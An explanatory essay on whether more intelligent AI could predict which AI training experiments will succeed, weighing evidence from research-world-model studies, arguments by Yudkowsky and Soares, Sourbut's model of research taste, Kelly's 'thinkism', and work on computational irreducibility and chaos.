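# Could More Intelligent AI Predict Which AI Experiments Will Succeed?

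## What an AI experiment is and why predicting one matters

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is largely experimental. Engineers have some theory of why their systems work, but rarely enough to calculate the effect of a particular change, so they make the change and measure the result. An *idea* is a proposed, untested change to a model, its training, its software or its hardware. An *experiment* tests an idea once and compares the result with a reference that lacks the change. Most ideas do not help, and every trial uses computing time or, for hardware, time in a chip factory. A person or machine that could identify the good ideas before testing them would need far fewer trials. Researchers disagree about how far a more intelligent AI could do this, and forecasts of the speed of AI progress depend partly on the answer.

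### One experiment, step by step

A language model is a program that predicts text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets them by passing text through the model and correcting its errors a little at a time. A training recipe specifies everything else: how the model's layers connect, what rule makes the corrections, how large each correction is (the learning rate), and how that size shrinks during training.

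Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, ran several hundred experiments of this sort on small models. Each began with a reference recipe and its validation loss, the error of the finished model on text outside its training data. They measured most of these losses in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text, so a lower figure is better. One of their reference models, with 486 million parameters and 8 billion tokens of training text, had a loss of 0.9959. A proposer (a person or an AI) then suggests a change, such as a different curve for shrinking the learning rate. A builder, in their case an AI coding agent, turns the suggestion into working code. The run trains a new model from scratch with the same size, data, token budget and hardware as before, and the researchers measure its loss. The *gain* is

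gain = reference loss − new loss,

so a model that finished at 0.9859 would have a gain of 0.01. Where a higher score is better, as with accuracy or speed, the subtraction goes the other way round. Researchers keep a change with a clear positive gain and drop the rest.

The word "clear" matters because two runs of the same recipe end with different losses. The starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text vary randomly between runs. Lin and colleagues trained each reference three times, and the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0008 for the 486-million-parameter model but 0.0056 for a smaller one from another family, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. An apparent gain of 0.003 would stand out from the noise for the first model but not for the second. This noise also limits how accurate predictions can be, because no forecaster, however intelligent,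 can foresee the random part of a single run.

The gain from a change depends on the reference it is compared with. Lin and colleagues found that changing how the learning rate falls improved all 15 runs on OLMo-3 models and 3 of 4 on Qwen3, but only 1 of 8 on the Marin family. They think this is because the Marin recipe already lets the learning rate fall to zero, which leaves little room for improvement. Of 300 proposals they ran across all their training tasks, 114 (38%) had a positive gain. That figure doesn't measure how well researchers guess, because Lin and colleagues drew the proposals from a library of plausible changes and chose them for variety rather than promise. It also counts gains small enough to be noise.

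A hardware experiment has the same structure. An engineer changes a chip design, say by giving each processing unit more memory, and simulates the new circuit in software to estimate its speed and power use. If the estimates look good, a factory makes test chips, which can take months, and the engineer measures them against the earlier design. Chip designers therefore already use simulation to predict a good deal before they build anything.

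### Why prediction has become the scarce skill

For a long time people had to write the code for every experiment by hand, which limited how many ideas they could test. AI agents now do much of this work, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that these agents can propose experiments faster than anyone can run them. Ideas were plentiful even before agents. According to *When Decades Become Days*, a Second Thoughts blog essay on a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress, researchers have many ideas but cannot tell in advance which will turn out well, and practitioners have likened the process to alchemy. Researchers are short of *experiment compute*, the computing power available for running trials, as opposed to serving users or training the final model.

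Lin and colleagues give a worked example of the cost. Training their 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chip, a GPU-hour being one such chip running for an hour. Suppose that someone wants to train an AI to propose better ideas by reinforcement learning, in which the AI makes many proposals and the training rewards those that work. A programme with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation needs

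100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 trials,

and at 45 GPU-hours each they would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues price a B200 at $14.208 an hour, which makes about $640 for one trial and over $16 million for the programme. They did not run it; the sum is their reason for rewarding predicted gains instead and checking only a small number of proposals with real runs. The dollar figure would move with the rental price of chips. Still, a model of this size is tiny beside the commercial ones, and a single trial at full commercial scale would cost vastly more.

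Predicting an experiment's result costs far less than running the experiment. Wang and colleagues paid about $6.30 to have a leading language model predict the results of 16 candidate changes, or some 40 cents each. A typical experiment of theirs took 42.3 GPU-hours on the older H100 chip, which comes to about $127 at $3 an hour, or roughly the cost of 320 predictions. Computing time varies with the subject of the experiment. Their totals imply an average of 16 GPU-hours for a trial of settings that make a finished model answer faster, and about 407 for a trial of reinforcement learning on programming problems. The 40 cents doesn't include the 171,862 GPU-hours Wang and colleagues used to produce their archive of past results, and the predictions improved when the model could consult such results.

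An *experiment record* is an entry in such an archive that describes a past experiment and its measured gain. Wang and colleagues' records include the reference recipe, the exact change to code or settings, the outcome, and details such as whether the run finished. A *research world model* is a model that predicts an experiment's gain without running the experiment. Wang and colleagues use an ordinary language model that reads a description of the reference, the proposed change and any permitted records, then returns a single estimate of the median gain. They ask for the median because repeated runs of the same change would give different gains.

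Several statistics measure how good such predictions are. The correlation r measures how closely predictions follow outcomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Its square, R², gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Spearman rank correlation compares the predicted order of the ideas with their measured order, and runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Order is often what matters, because a researcher who can run only 3 of 16 candidates needs to know which are the best but doesn't need to know their exact gains in advance.

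### Blind search, by degrees

*Blind search* means trying changes in an order unrelated to whether they will succeed. The term goes back to the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", in which a thinker produces variations, tests them and keeps the ones that work. Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell gave examples and a few criteria of blindness but no strict definition. Campbell also did not require the variations to be random. For example, someone might test every learning rate on a list from smallest to largest, and the search would still be blind if no rate looked more promising than the others.

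Simonton measures how blind a variation is by v, the searcher's prior knowledge of how useful it will prove. The value runs from 0 for ignorance, where the variation is blindest, through about 0.5 for an educated guess to 1 for full expertise. In his example, James Watson used models to find out how the four bases fit together inside the DNA double helix. Watson knew that one of four available combinations had to work, so v was about a quarter for each. He did not use Chargaff's rules, regularities that an earlier biochemist had measured in the proportions of the bases. Simonton remarks that these rules would have made the search far less blind, which suggests that records of past measurements could have replaced some of the trials.

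A search can also be guided and blind at once. Simonton writes p for the initial probability that a thinker comes up with a variation and u for its eventual usefulness, both between 0 and 1, and defines

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v) and sightedness = p × u × v.

With p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5, both come to 0.25. Most AI research probably falls in this middle range, where researchers' hunches beat chance but fall short of knowledge. Oddly, creativity falls to zero as v approaches 1, so an idea whose success an AI foresaw with certainty would count as uncreative however useful it was. This follows from the definition and isn't evidence that such foresight is impossible.

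A high failure rate does not prove that researchers chose their experiments blindly. If one idea in a thousand works and a laboratory succeeds with one trial in twenty, its researchers fail 95% of the time but still choose fifty times better than chance. To judge how blindly they chose, we need to know how often ideas picked at random would have worked.

Campbell made a much larger claim, calling the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", as quoted in *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko's book on selection theories of knowledge. People don't tackle practical problems by trying things at random, but the essay *The Principle of Blind Variation*, following Campbell's later work, argues that even guided search depends on trial and error, because that is how the knowledge guiding it was first gained. Even if that is true of all knowledge, it doesn't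 settle how many new trials a searcher with many earlier results still needs. *Without Miracles* also concedes that one formulation of the theory makes it true by definition.

Gabora (2013) objects that creative work does not consist of separate variants competing for selection. When Picasso sketched for his painting *Guernica*, each sketch changed the standards by which he judged the next. AI research is partly like this, because a successful change often becomes part of the next reference recipe. The objection applies less to the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who compare every change within one setting to the same fixed reference.

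### Proposing, predicting and learning

AI researchers use the term *research taste* for skill at choosing experiments and directions that turn out well. People often conflate three abilities when they discuss it: proposing good ideas, predicting the results of ideas already proposed, and learning more from each result.

These abilities can occur separately. Lin and colleagues use one language model to propose changes and a different one to predict their gains. A system that proposes many changes but can't predict their gains has to test them all. Good prediction saves computing time, but it leads to no discoveries if the ideas being ranked are all poor. The learning-rate change described above shows what learning more from a result can mean. It improved 19 of the 27 runs on the three families, so a researcher who noted only that total would expect it to help about 70% of the time. A researcher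 who noticed that it fails where the learning rate already falls to zero could decide in advance which models to try it on. Learning more from results therefore improves later predictions, but only after the experiments have been run.

Second Thoughts similarly distinguishes choosing better experiments from learning more from each one. It separates both from running experiments with less compute, for instance by catching bugs or testing on smaller models. Using less compute per experiment speeds up research even if nobody gets better at predicting results.

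The main questions are how much better a more intelligent AI could predict experimental results, whether the improvement would come from intelligence or from more records of past experiments, and how many trials it would save. Some people expect a sufficiently capable AI to work out most results from theory and existing data, and to run experiments mainly as a check. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the Second Thoughts essay, takes the opposite view, that AIs would need new experiments for each further capability at which they are supposed to become superhuman. Second Thoughts describes a middle view, in which AIs would keep running experiments but choose them better, multiplying the value of each trial.

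## The case that better thinking can replace experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. A common objection to their argument is that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments. They answer it in the book's online supplement, on a page called *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

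Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would spend some of their time waiting for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster overall. They think the analogy overstates the problem, though, because a faster car doesn't shorten the hour in the shop, whereas a better reasoner can reduce the number and length of the tests it needs.

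### Six ways to manage with fewer tests

Sometimes existing data already contain the answer, and a better reasoner would find it. Yudkowsky and Soares point to AIs that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. This works because engineers know enough about mechanics to program a realistic simulator, so the simulated trials draw on earlier measurements. AI researchers have no equally good simulator of a training run, but they have old results and recipes. For example, a careful reader of the Marin recipe might have predicted without any runs that Lin and colleagues' change to the learning rate would rarely help there.

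A reasoner can also look for a faster test that is equally reliable, or run many small, noisy tests in parallel. Averaging n independent runs shrinks the random error by a factor of √n, so 16 runs with four times the noise are together as informative as one precise run. If the noisy runs are short, the reasoner gets the answer sooner. However, averaging does not remove a consistent error, such as the one that arises when small models respond to a change differently from large ones.

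Testing several ideas in one run could reduce the number of experiments further. If exactly one of 1,024 ideas works, testing them one at a time takes about 512 trials on average. If a researcher could put half of them into a single run, a gain would show that the good idea was in that half, and repeated halving would find it in ten runs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that combined tests give complicated data, but they expect a fast thinker to untangle it with fewer resources than separate tests would take. However, changes to a training recipe can interact, and a model with 512 untested changes would probably fail to train. The method is much better suited to a handful of changes to separate parts of a system.

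Better instruments can also save time. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI might order one bacterium with genes for making all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project as a historical example. By their account, it was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years using improved methods. However, those methods made measurement faster and did not replace it with reasoning. The project also saved only 13% of the planned time and 10% of the planned budget.

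Finally, a designer who cannot tell which of ten guesses is right can sometimes skip the test by building a device that works whichever one is right. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This approach is practical only when the right answer is among the guesses and the possibilities are few. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

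Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes as evidence that people substitute thought for trials. Software engineers can change a program cheaply, so they often try things and fix whatever breaks. Trials in space are expensive, so probe builders design carefully and include general-purpose instruments they can control from Earth. The number of trials in a field therefore depends partly on what a trial costs, and the heavy use of experiments in AI research doesn't prove that researchers need them all. However, probe builders know the laws of motion their craft will follow, and they can test its parts on the ground. AI researchers have no theory of training nearly as reliable as Newton's mechanics.

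### How much Einstein already knew

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of learning a lot from few observations is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein completed it in 1915, and Frank Watson Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested it on new data in 1919 by photographing stars near the eclipsed sun. They found that the sun's gravity bent the starlight as Einstein had predicted. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the wait did not delay real progress, because the theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. They think people demand new observations to guard against hindsight, bias and cheating, and that a better reasoner could do without this safeguard. A more capable civilisation could also have tested the theory sooner, for instance with clocks on satellites.

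Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument in terms of information. Each bit of information can halve a set of equally likely hypotheses, so picking out one in a million takes about 20 bits. He infers in *Einstein’s Arrogance* that Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out his equations when he first thought of them. Yet he writes in *Einstein’s Speed* that Einstein had almost no experimental data.

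Both statements can be true only if the rest of physics counts as evidence. Einstein started from his own special relativity, which rested on Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and on evidence that the speed of light is constant. He also had centuries of astronomers' records of Mercury. General relativity needed few new experiments because physicists and astronomers had already made so many measurements. Even so, Einstein's reasoning first led him to the wrong equations. He spent more than a year on them, then abandoned them partly because they gave the wrong figure for Mercury. That correction came from old data, as Yudkowsky and Soares would recommend.

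Einstein may also be an example chosen because he succeeded. If a thousand able theorists each proposed an elegant theory with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, one of them would be right on average, and would later seem to have hardly needed a test. A theorist can also guess correctly with incomplete evidence, since someone with 19 of the 20 bits needed to find one hypothesis in a million has two candidates left and will pick the right one half the time. To judge how reliable Einstein's method was, we would need to know how many theories seemed equally convincing to good physicists and then failed, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't give that number.

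Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind draws a different lesson from the same case. In *LLMs can’t jump*, a position paper about the systems of early 2026, Zahavy (2026) argues that generative AI is good at finding statistical patterns and is rapidly getting better at formal proof, but has no mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses. He also argues that theories that treat creativity as compressing data cannot explain discoveries made when data were scarce. If he is right, the weakness would limit AI's ability to propose new kinds of ideas more than its ability to rank ideas already proposed.

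### General relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes the argument much further. On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second. Over about six weeks they spell out 4,194,304 bits, which people arrange into a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. Scientists study the grid for ten years and arrive at two main theories, one of which is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits are enough to favour this theory over the other. After the third, the scientists revise their laws of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

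Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein was far from using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, could come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

He compares human science with a theoretical limit called Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each program's initial weight halves with every extra bit of length (it is proportional to 2⁻ᴸ for a program of L bits), and all the weights are then updated on the evidence. On average, one more bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Human scientists fall far short of this limit, but so must any physical machine, because Solomonoff induction requires unlimited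 computing power. The limit therefore doesn't show how close a real AI could come, or how much computing power it would need. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 blog post about the same passage, objects that a system has to build its inferences in sequence and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the apple claim in 2023. titotal takes the claim to mean that the AI would have good reason to believe these theories, since even a monkey typing at random could produce the equations. Three frames give two displacements, and the difference between them is enough to suggest acceleration. A few more frames would show that the acceleration is constant, and after that each new frame adds very little.

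Newton's law also concerns the attraction between masses, which the webcam cannot detect. titotal imagines two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Left alone in space, each apple would move about a millionth of a millimetre toward the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the mass, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force of attraction between the two apples. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a ball of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. The webcam shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which would look like evidence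 against Newton to someone who knows nothing of the Earth.

Other explanations fit the video equally well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. The AI also couldn't tell that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because gravity changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still, and took measurements of angles such as the drift in Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal adds that the sample pictures in the post, an apple and a patch of grass, came from computer animations whose code contained neither theory.

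The best defence comes from a commenter on titotal's post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, who points out that Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would conclude it was true. On Earth, Newton's theory and general relativity predict almost the same motion, so evidence for Newton's formula doesn't favour his theory over Einstein's. The choice then depends on which theory is simpler. Newton's looks simpler to us partly because we learn flat geometry first, and a mind equally familiar with curved geometry might rate the two about equally simple. titotal had argued that Newton's law takes fewer lines of code to simulate. The commenter replies that ease of computation differs from simplicity, and that physicists consider some theories elegant even though they are very hard to compute.

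titotal accepts that general relativity could be the simplest theory for someone with everything Einstein knew, but an AI with three frames would not have that knowledge. The commenter then declines to defend the claim about three frames and says that it may be an overstatement. Another participant notes that a hypothesis has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics. The description of the scene could take far more bits than the laws, so the simplest overall account of the video might well contain the wrong laws.

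titotal therefore wins on the literal claim. A more modest version, in a summary reposted as *SEQ RERUN: That Alien Message*, is that a large team of experts could work out something like constant acceleration from a frame or two. Even that needs at least three frames, unless other clues in the picture help. What survives of Yudkowsky's argument is that a better reasoner could think of the right hypothesis much sooner, and would then know which observation to look for. titotal also concedes that no real AI would be as short of data as the one with the webcam.

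### Human design and natural selection

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, offers different evidence, a comparison between engineers and natural selection. Selection comes close to a purely blind search, because mutations arise without regard to whether they will help. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers a fitness advantage s, so that they leave 1 + s times as many offspring as average. It has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000,

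2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations,

and the chance of success is only 6%. The same useful mutation would have to arise about 17 times, on average, before it took hold. At 25 years per generation, the spread would then take some 22,000 years. An engineer who finds a 3% improvement can put it in the next model.

Engineers can also reach designs that natural selection almost never produces. Natural selection can build a new organ only if each step toward it is useful in itself, and half a wheel isn't useful. Freely rotating wheels have evolved only a few times, for example in ATP synthase, a molecule in living cells. An engineer can picture the whole wheel before making any of it. Yudkowsky concludes that improving intelligence should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection, although selection had a long head start.

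The comparison shows that foresight can save an enormous number of trials, but human researchers already have some foresight. If one in twenty of a laboratory's trials succeeds, perfect prediction could reduce the number of trials per success by at most another factor of 20, however rare good ideas are. More intelligence could help beyond that only by finding ideas with larger gains or by reducing the resources each trial needs.

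Yudkowsky discusses a related objection, that humans outdid chimpanzees by crossing thresholds that can be crossed only once, such as gaining the ability to build up knowledge through language. He accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that a species as young as ours is already 99% of the way past one, when it could as easily be 10% or 0.03%. His guess is reasonable, but he has no measurements to support it.

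*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an older blog post, accepts that intelligence can plan ahead and jump gaps that evolution cannot. But it argues that intelligence and evolution both depend on luck for real novelty, and that nobody has shown how large the advantage of intelligence is relative to the resources it requires. The post also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later commenter pointed out that a program has since done so. It learned by playing a vast number of games against itself, each of which took very little computation, so its success came from being able to run many trials as well as from better thinking.

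### What the view predicts about AI research

AI research differs from the apple example in a way that favours Yudkowsky and Soares. The webcam frames do not contain the information needed to choose between theories of gravity. In a training run, the recipe, the text and the hardware determine the result, apart from some random variation, and researchers can inspect all three. To replace the experiment, a predictor would still have to work out the result with much less computation than training the model takes, which might be impossible if training is chaotic or has no computational shortcut.

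Yudkowsky also suggests a way to tell what limits a field. Most laboratories close at night so their researchers can sleep, which implies that researchers' thinking limits progress more than equipment does. Particle physicists and astronomers schedule every minute on their machines, so thinking twice as fast might only frustrate them more. AI research today looks more like particle physics by this test, because researchers compete for time on computers that run day and night. But Yudkowsky distinguishes faster scientists from smarter ones, who might get more out of existing data or ask better questions.

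He used protein structure prediction as an example of a problem that an AI might solve by thought alone. DeepMind's AlphaFold program has since predicted the shapes of many proteins without a new laboratory measurement for each. But its developers trained it on a large archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades, so it is evidence for the value of past measurements as well as better algorithms. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's loss from smaller training runs, are a similar case within AI research.

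If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a more capable model should predict gains better than a weaker one with the same experiment records, even for kinds of change the records do not cover. Its errors should shrink towards the random variation between repeated runs. AI agents built on such models should need fewer trials to achieve a given improvement, and should design trials that answer several questions at once. It would be evidence against their view if predictions stopped improving as models became more capable and got better only when researchers added new results to the records.

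## The case that experiments cannot be skipped

Oliver Sourbut accepts that a more intelligent AI would choose its experiments better than people do, but he argues that it would still have to run them. Writing in 2025, he imagines a researcher who thinks inhumanly fast, reasons better than anyone alive and has as much general knowledge as the rest of the world combined. Even this researcher, he says, would need experiments to learn details that nobody has observed.

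### How researchers gain and lose taste

Sourbut traces research output to the number of experiments a group runs, how much it learns from each result, and how well it chooses what to run. He treats experiment compute and taste in choosing experiments as nearly direct multipliers of output. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 experiments a month and one in ten is useful. It gets two useful results a month, and would get four if it doubled either the number of experiments or the useful share. A group also learns less from running 100 experiments at once than from running them one after another, because it can't use the early results to choose the later experiments.

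Treating output as a product of these factors assumes that a group that runs no experiments produces nothing, however good its taste. Yudkowsky and Soares would add a term for what a good reasoner can learn from existing data. Sourbut therefore needs a reason to think that this term is small, and the reason he gives is how people acquire taste.

On his account, taste is a learned feel for which experiments will be informative, and researchers develop it by seeing how experiments in their own field turn out. Someone without training has no instinct for which tests will reveal most about a new material. Some general habits carry over between fields, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, but experts who change fields almost always need time in the new one before they contribute much. Taste also loses value. People forget, and in a fast-moving field the open questions change, so hunches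 that used to be good become misleading. Sourbut compares taste to a stock of capital that wears out. The simplest equation for such a stock is

change in T per year = sE − δT,

where T is a group's taste, E is the number of experiments it observes each year, s is the taste it gains from each one, and δ is the fraction of its taste that goes out of date each year. The stock settles at T = sE/δ. An AI that learned twice as much from each experiment as its human rivals would therefore end up with twice their taste, and would keep that lead for as long as both sides went on experimenting. A head start without new experiments would not last. If δ were 0.5, an AI that began with eight times its rivals' taste and then saw no new results would fall to their level in three years.

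Sourbut gives no estimate of δ, and it may differ between researchers. Explanations probably go out of date more slowly than rules of thumb. For instance, a researcher who knew why Lin and colleagues' learning-rate change helped the OLMo-3 models would not have expected it to help Marin. A better reasoner might therefore have a lower δ as well as a higher s.

Sourbut sees three ways for an AI to get better at choosing experiments. It could observe far more of them, learn more from each, or make up for weak taste with an enormous amount of deliberation. He expects little from deliberation, and illustrates this with a deliberately naive model in which a thinker generates many proposals and picks the best. If proposal quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.51, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. Going from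 100 proposals to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much thinking but adds only about 1.3 standard deviations, even if the thinker always recognises the best proposal.

This result depends on the value of proposals following a bell curve. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, long searches gain much more. For some such distributions, the value of the best proposal grows with the square root of the number considered, so a hundred times as much thinking finds an idea ten times as good. Sourbut also points out that real reasoning can refine and combine earlier proposals instead of starting afresh each time. He presents his claim about steeply diminishing returns as a conjecture.

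### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Collecting that data takes days, months or years of experiments on living things, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly adds that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He still expects AI to speed up science and to generate questions no human would ask. Kelly (2017) later wrote that he saw no evidence for five assumptions behind predictions of superintelligence, including the assumption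 that it could solve most of our problems.

The remark about the collider is too strong, since scientists sometimes learn new things from old data, as Einstein did from the records of Mercury's orbit. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog reply to Kelly, gives examples of people who had everything they needed for an invention but didn't make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight was in 1783. The reply also mentions a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits.

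But the participants must have seen pictures of Napoleon before. Picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones takes only about 13 bits, so 168 bits could easily be enough. As Sourbut would expect, a little new data is very useful to someone who already has a lot of old data. *Think Twice* acknowledges that science needs experiments. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to find, but it offers no measurements to support that ratio.

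Kelly's example of the cell also applies poorly to AI research. A training run is a computation with no natural pace, so faster chips shorten it. AI researchers can speed up their experiments in ways that biologists cannot. Skipping an experiment is harder, because for some computations there may be no quicker way to get the result than to run them.

### Systems with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, studies simple programs called cellular automata. The most basic kind is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a rule gives every cell a new colour based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some rules produce patterns that are easy to predict. Others produce patterns so complicated that the only known way to find the millionth row is to compute all the rows before it. Wolfram calls such systems computationally irreducible. In *Can AI Solve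 Science?* (2024), he argues that no person or AI can systematically predict their results without working through the steps, because the predictor's own computations are no more sophisticated than the system's.

Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour, then had it continue new patterns. It usually got the simple parts right and the complicated parts only vaguely right. One small network can't show what a far more capable AI would do, and Wolfram acknowledges that better engineering could conceivably change even his general conclusions.

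*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* links machine learning to irreducibility. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a related argument. It treats neural network training as a complex dynamical system, with feedback and a strong sensitivity to the starting parameters and the data. Feedback in particular has pushed researchers away from theory and towards experiments. The paper concludes that training is hard to understand because of the system's structure, not because of any limit on human cognition. If that is right, a more intelligent researcher would face the same difficulty. However, understanding how training unfolds may be harder than predicting its final score.

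The pressure of a gas is much easier to predict than the paths of its molecules. An office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions (Sornette and Osorio, 2010, *Prediction*). But the pressure follows a short formula, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. We can therefore predict, without tracking any molecules, that heating a sealed room from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by 10%.

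Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for similar summaries of Wolfram's automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped N neighbouring cells into a block and replaced each block with one cell that kept only part of the information. They then searched for a new rule that the summary would follow. The summary works if two procedures always give the same answer:

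summary of (the original after N × t steps) = the new rule run for t steps on (the summary of the start).

For example, rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A black patch therefore loses one block from each end at every step. A patch of 100 blocks disappears after 50 steps of rule 128, or 150 steps of rule 146, and we can calculate this without running either rule.

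They found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules, but some are as complicated as the original rules. Rule 110 was the only rule they knew to be proven irreducible, and its simple summary is trivial. It records where the pattern white-black-white-black-white occurs, and because rule 110 never produces this pattern, the summary is blank after the first step. For the other 16 rules, including the seemingly random rule 30, they found no summary and couldn't tell whether more computing power would help. An irreducible system can therefore have a predictable summary, but that summary may not be useful. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes too far when it attributes irreducibility to our failure to find the right variables.

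Fortunately, AI researchers mostly want a summary, such as a language model's loss, which is an average over a huge number of predictions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss follows regular power laws as compute, data or parameters grow. Other properties are less regular. For example, researchers still have trouble predicting when a model will withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make it fail.

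The gain from a change is harder to predict than the loss, because it is a small difference between two much larger numbers. A gain of 0.01 on Lin and colleagues' reference loss of 0.9959 is a change of 1%. Someone using a formula that predicted each loss to within 1% could not tell whether the change had helped, unless the two errors largely cancelled. So scaling laws don't show that anyone can predict gains. Such predictions may still be possible in an irreducible system, because Wolfram says these systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that someone can work out with limited effort. He also thinks AI is useful where an answer that is about 80% right will do, for example in picking out candidates. A researcher with 16 ideas and time to test 3 needs this kind of help.

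### Chaos in the weather and in training

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argue that chaos limits what even an AI with unlimited computing power could predict, because no measurement is perfectly precise. If an initial error e grows to e × exp(λt) after a time t, where λ sets the rate of growth, it reaches the largest tolerable error a at

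t = ln(a/e)/λ.

In a chaotic system, the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by about ten days. Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

Training is chaotic in this sense, at least at first. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, although the effect faded quickly as training went on. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared two networks trained with the same random seed, except that one had a single parameter multiplied by 1.001 early in the run. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks gave different answers to 5.14% of the test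 questions, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different random seeds.

Two networks can give different answers to one question in twenty and still answer the same number correctly. Across Lin and colleagues' three runs of their 486-million-parameter model, the standard deviation of the loss was less than 0.1% of the loss. The final score can therefore be stable even when individual answers vary chaotically between runs. It may still be possible to predict the average effect of a change despite the remaining variation in the score.

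Heninger and Johnson agree that people can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems. They add that in some systems the statistics change unpredictably, and others can settle into very different behaviour depending on how they start. A model that learned a skill in half its runs and never in the others would be an example, and no one could tell from theory or a few past runs which result the next would give.

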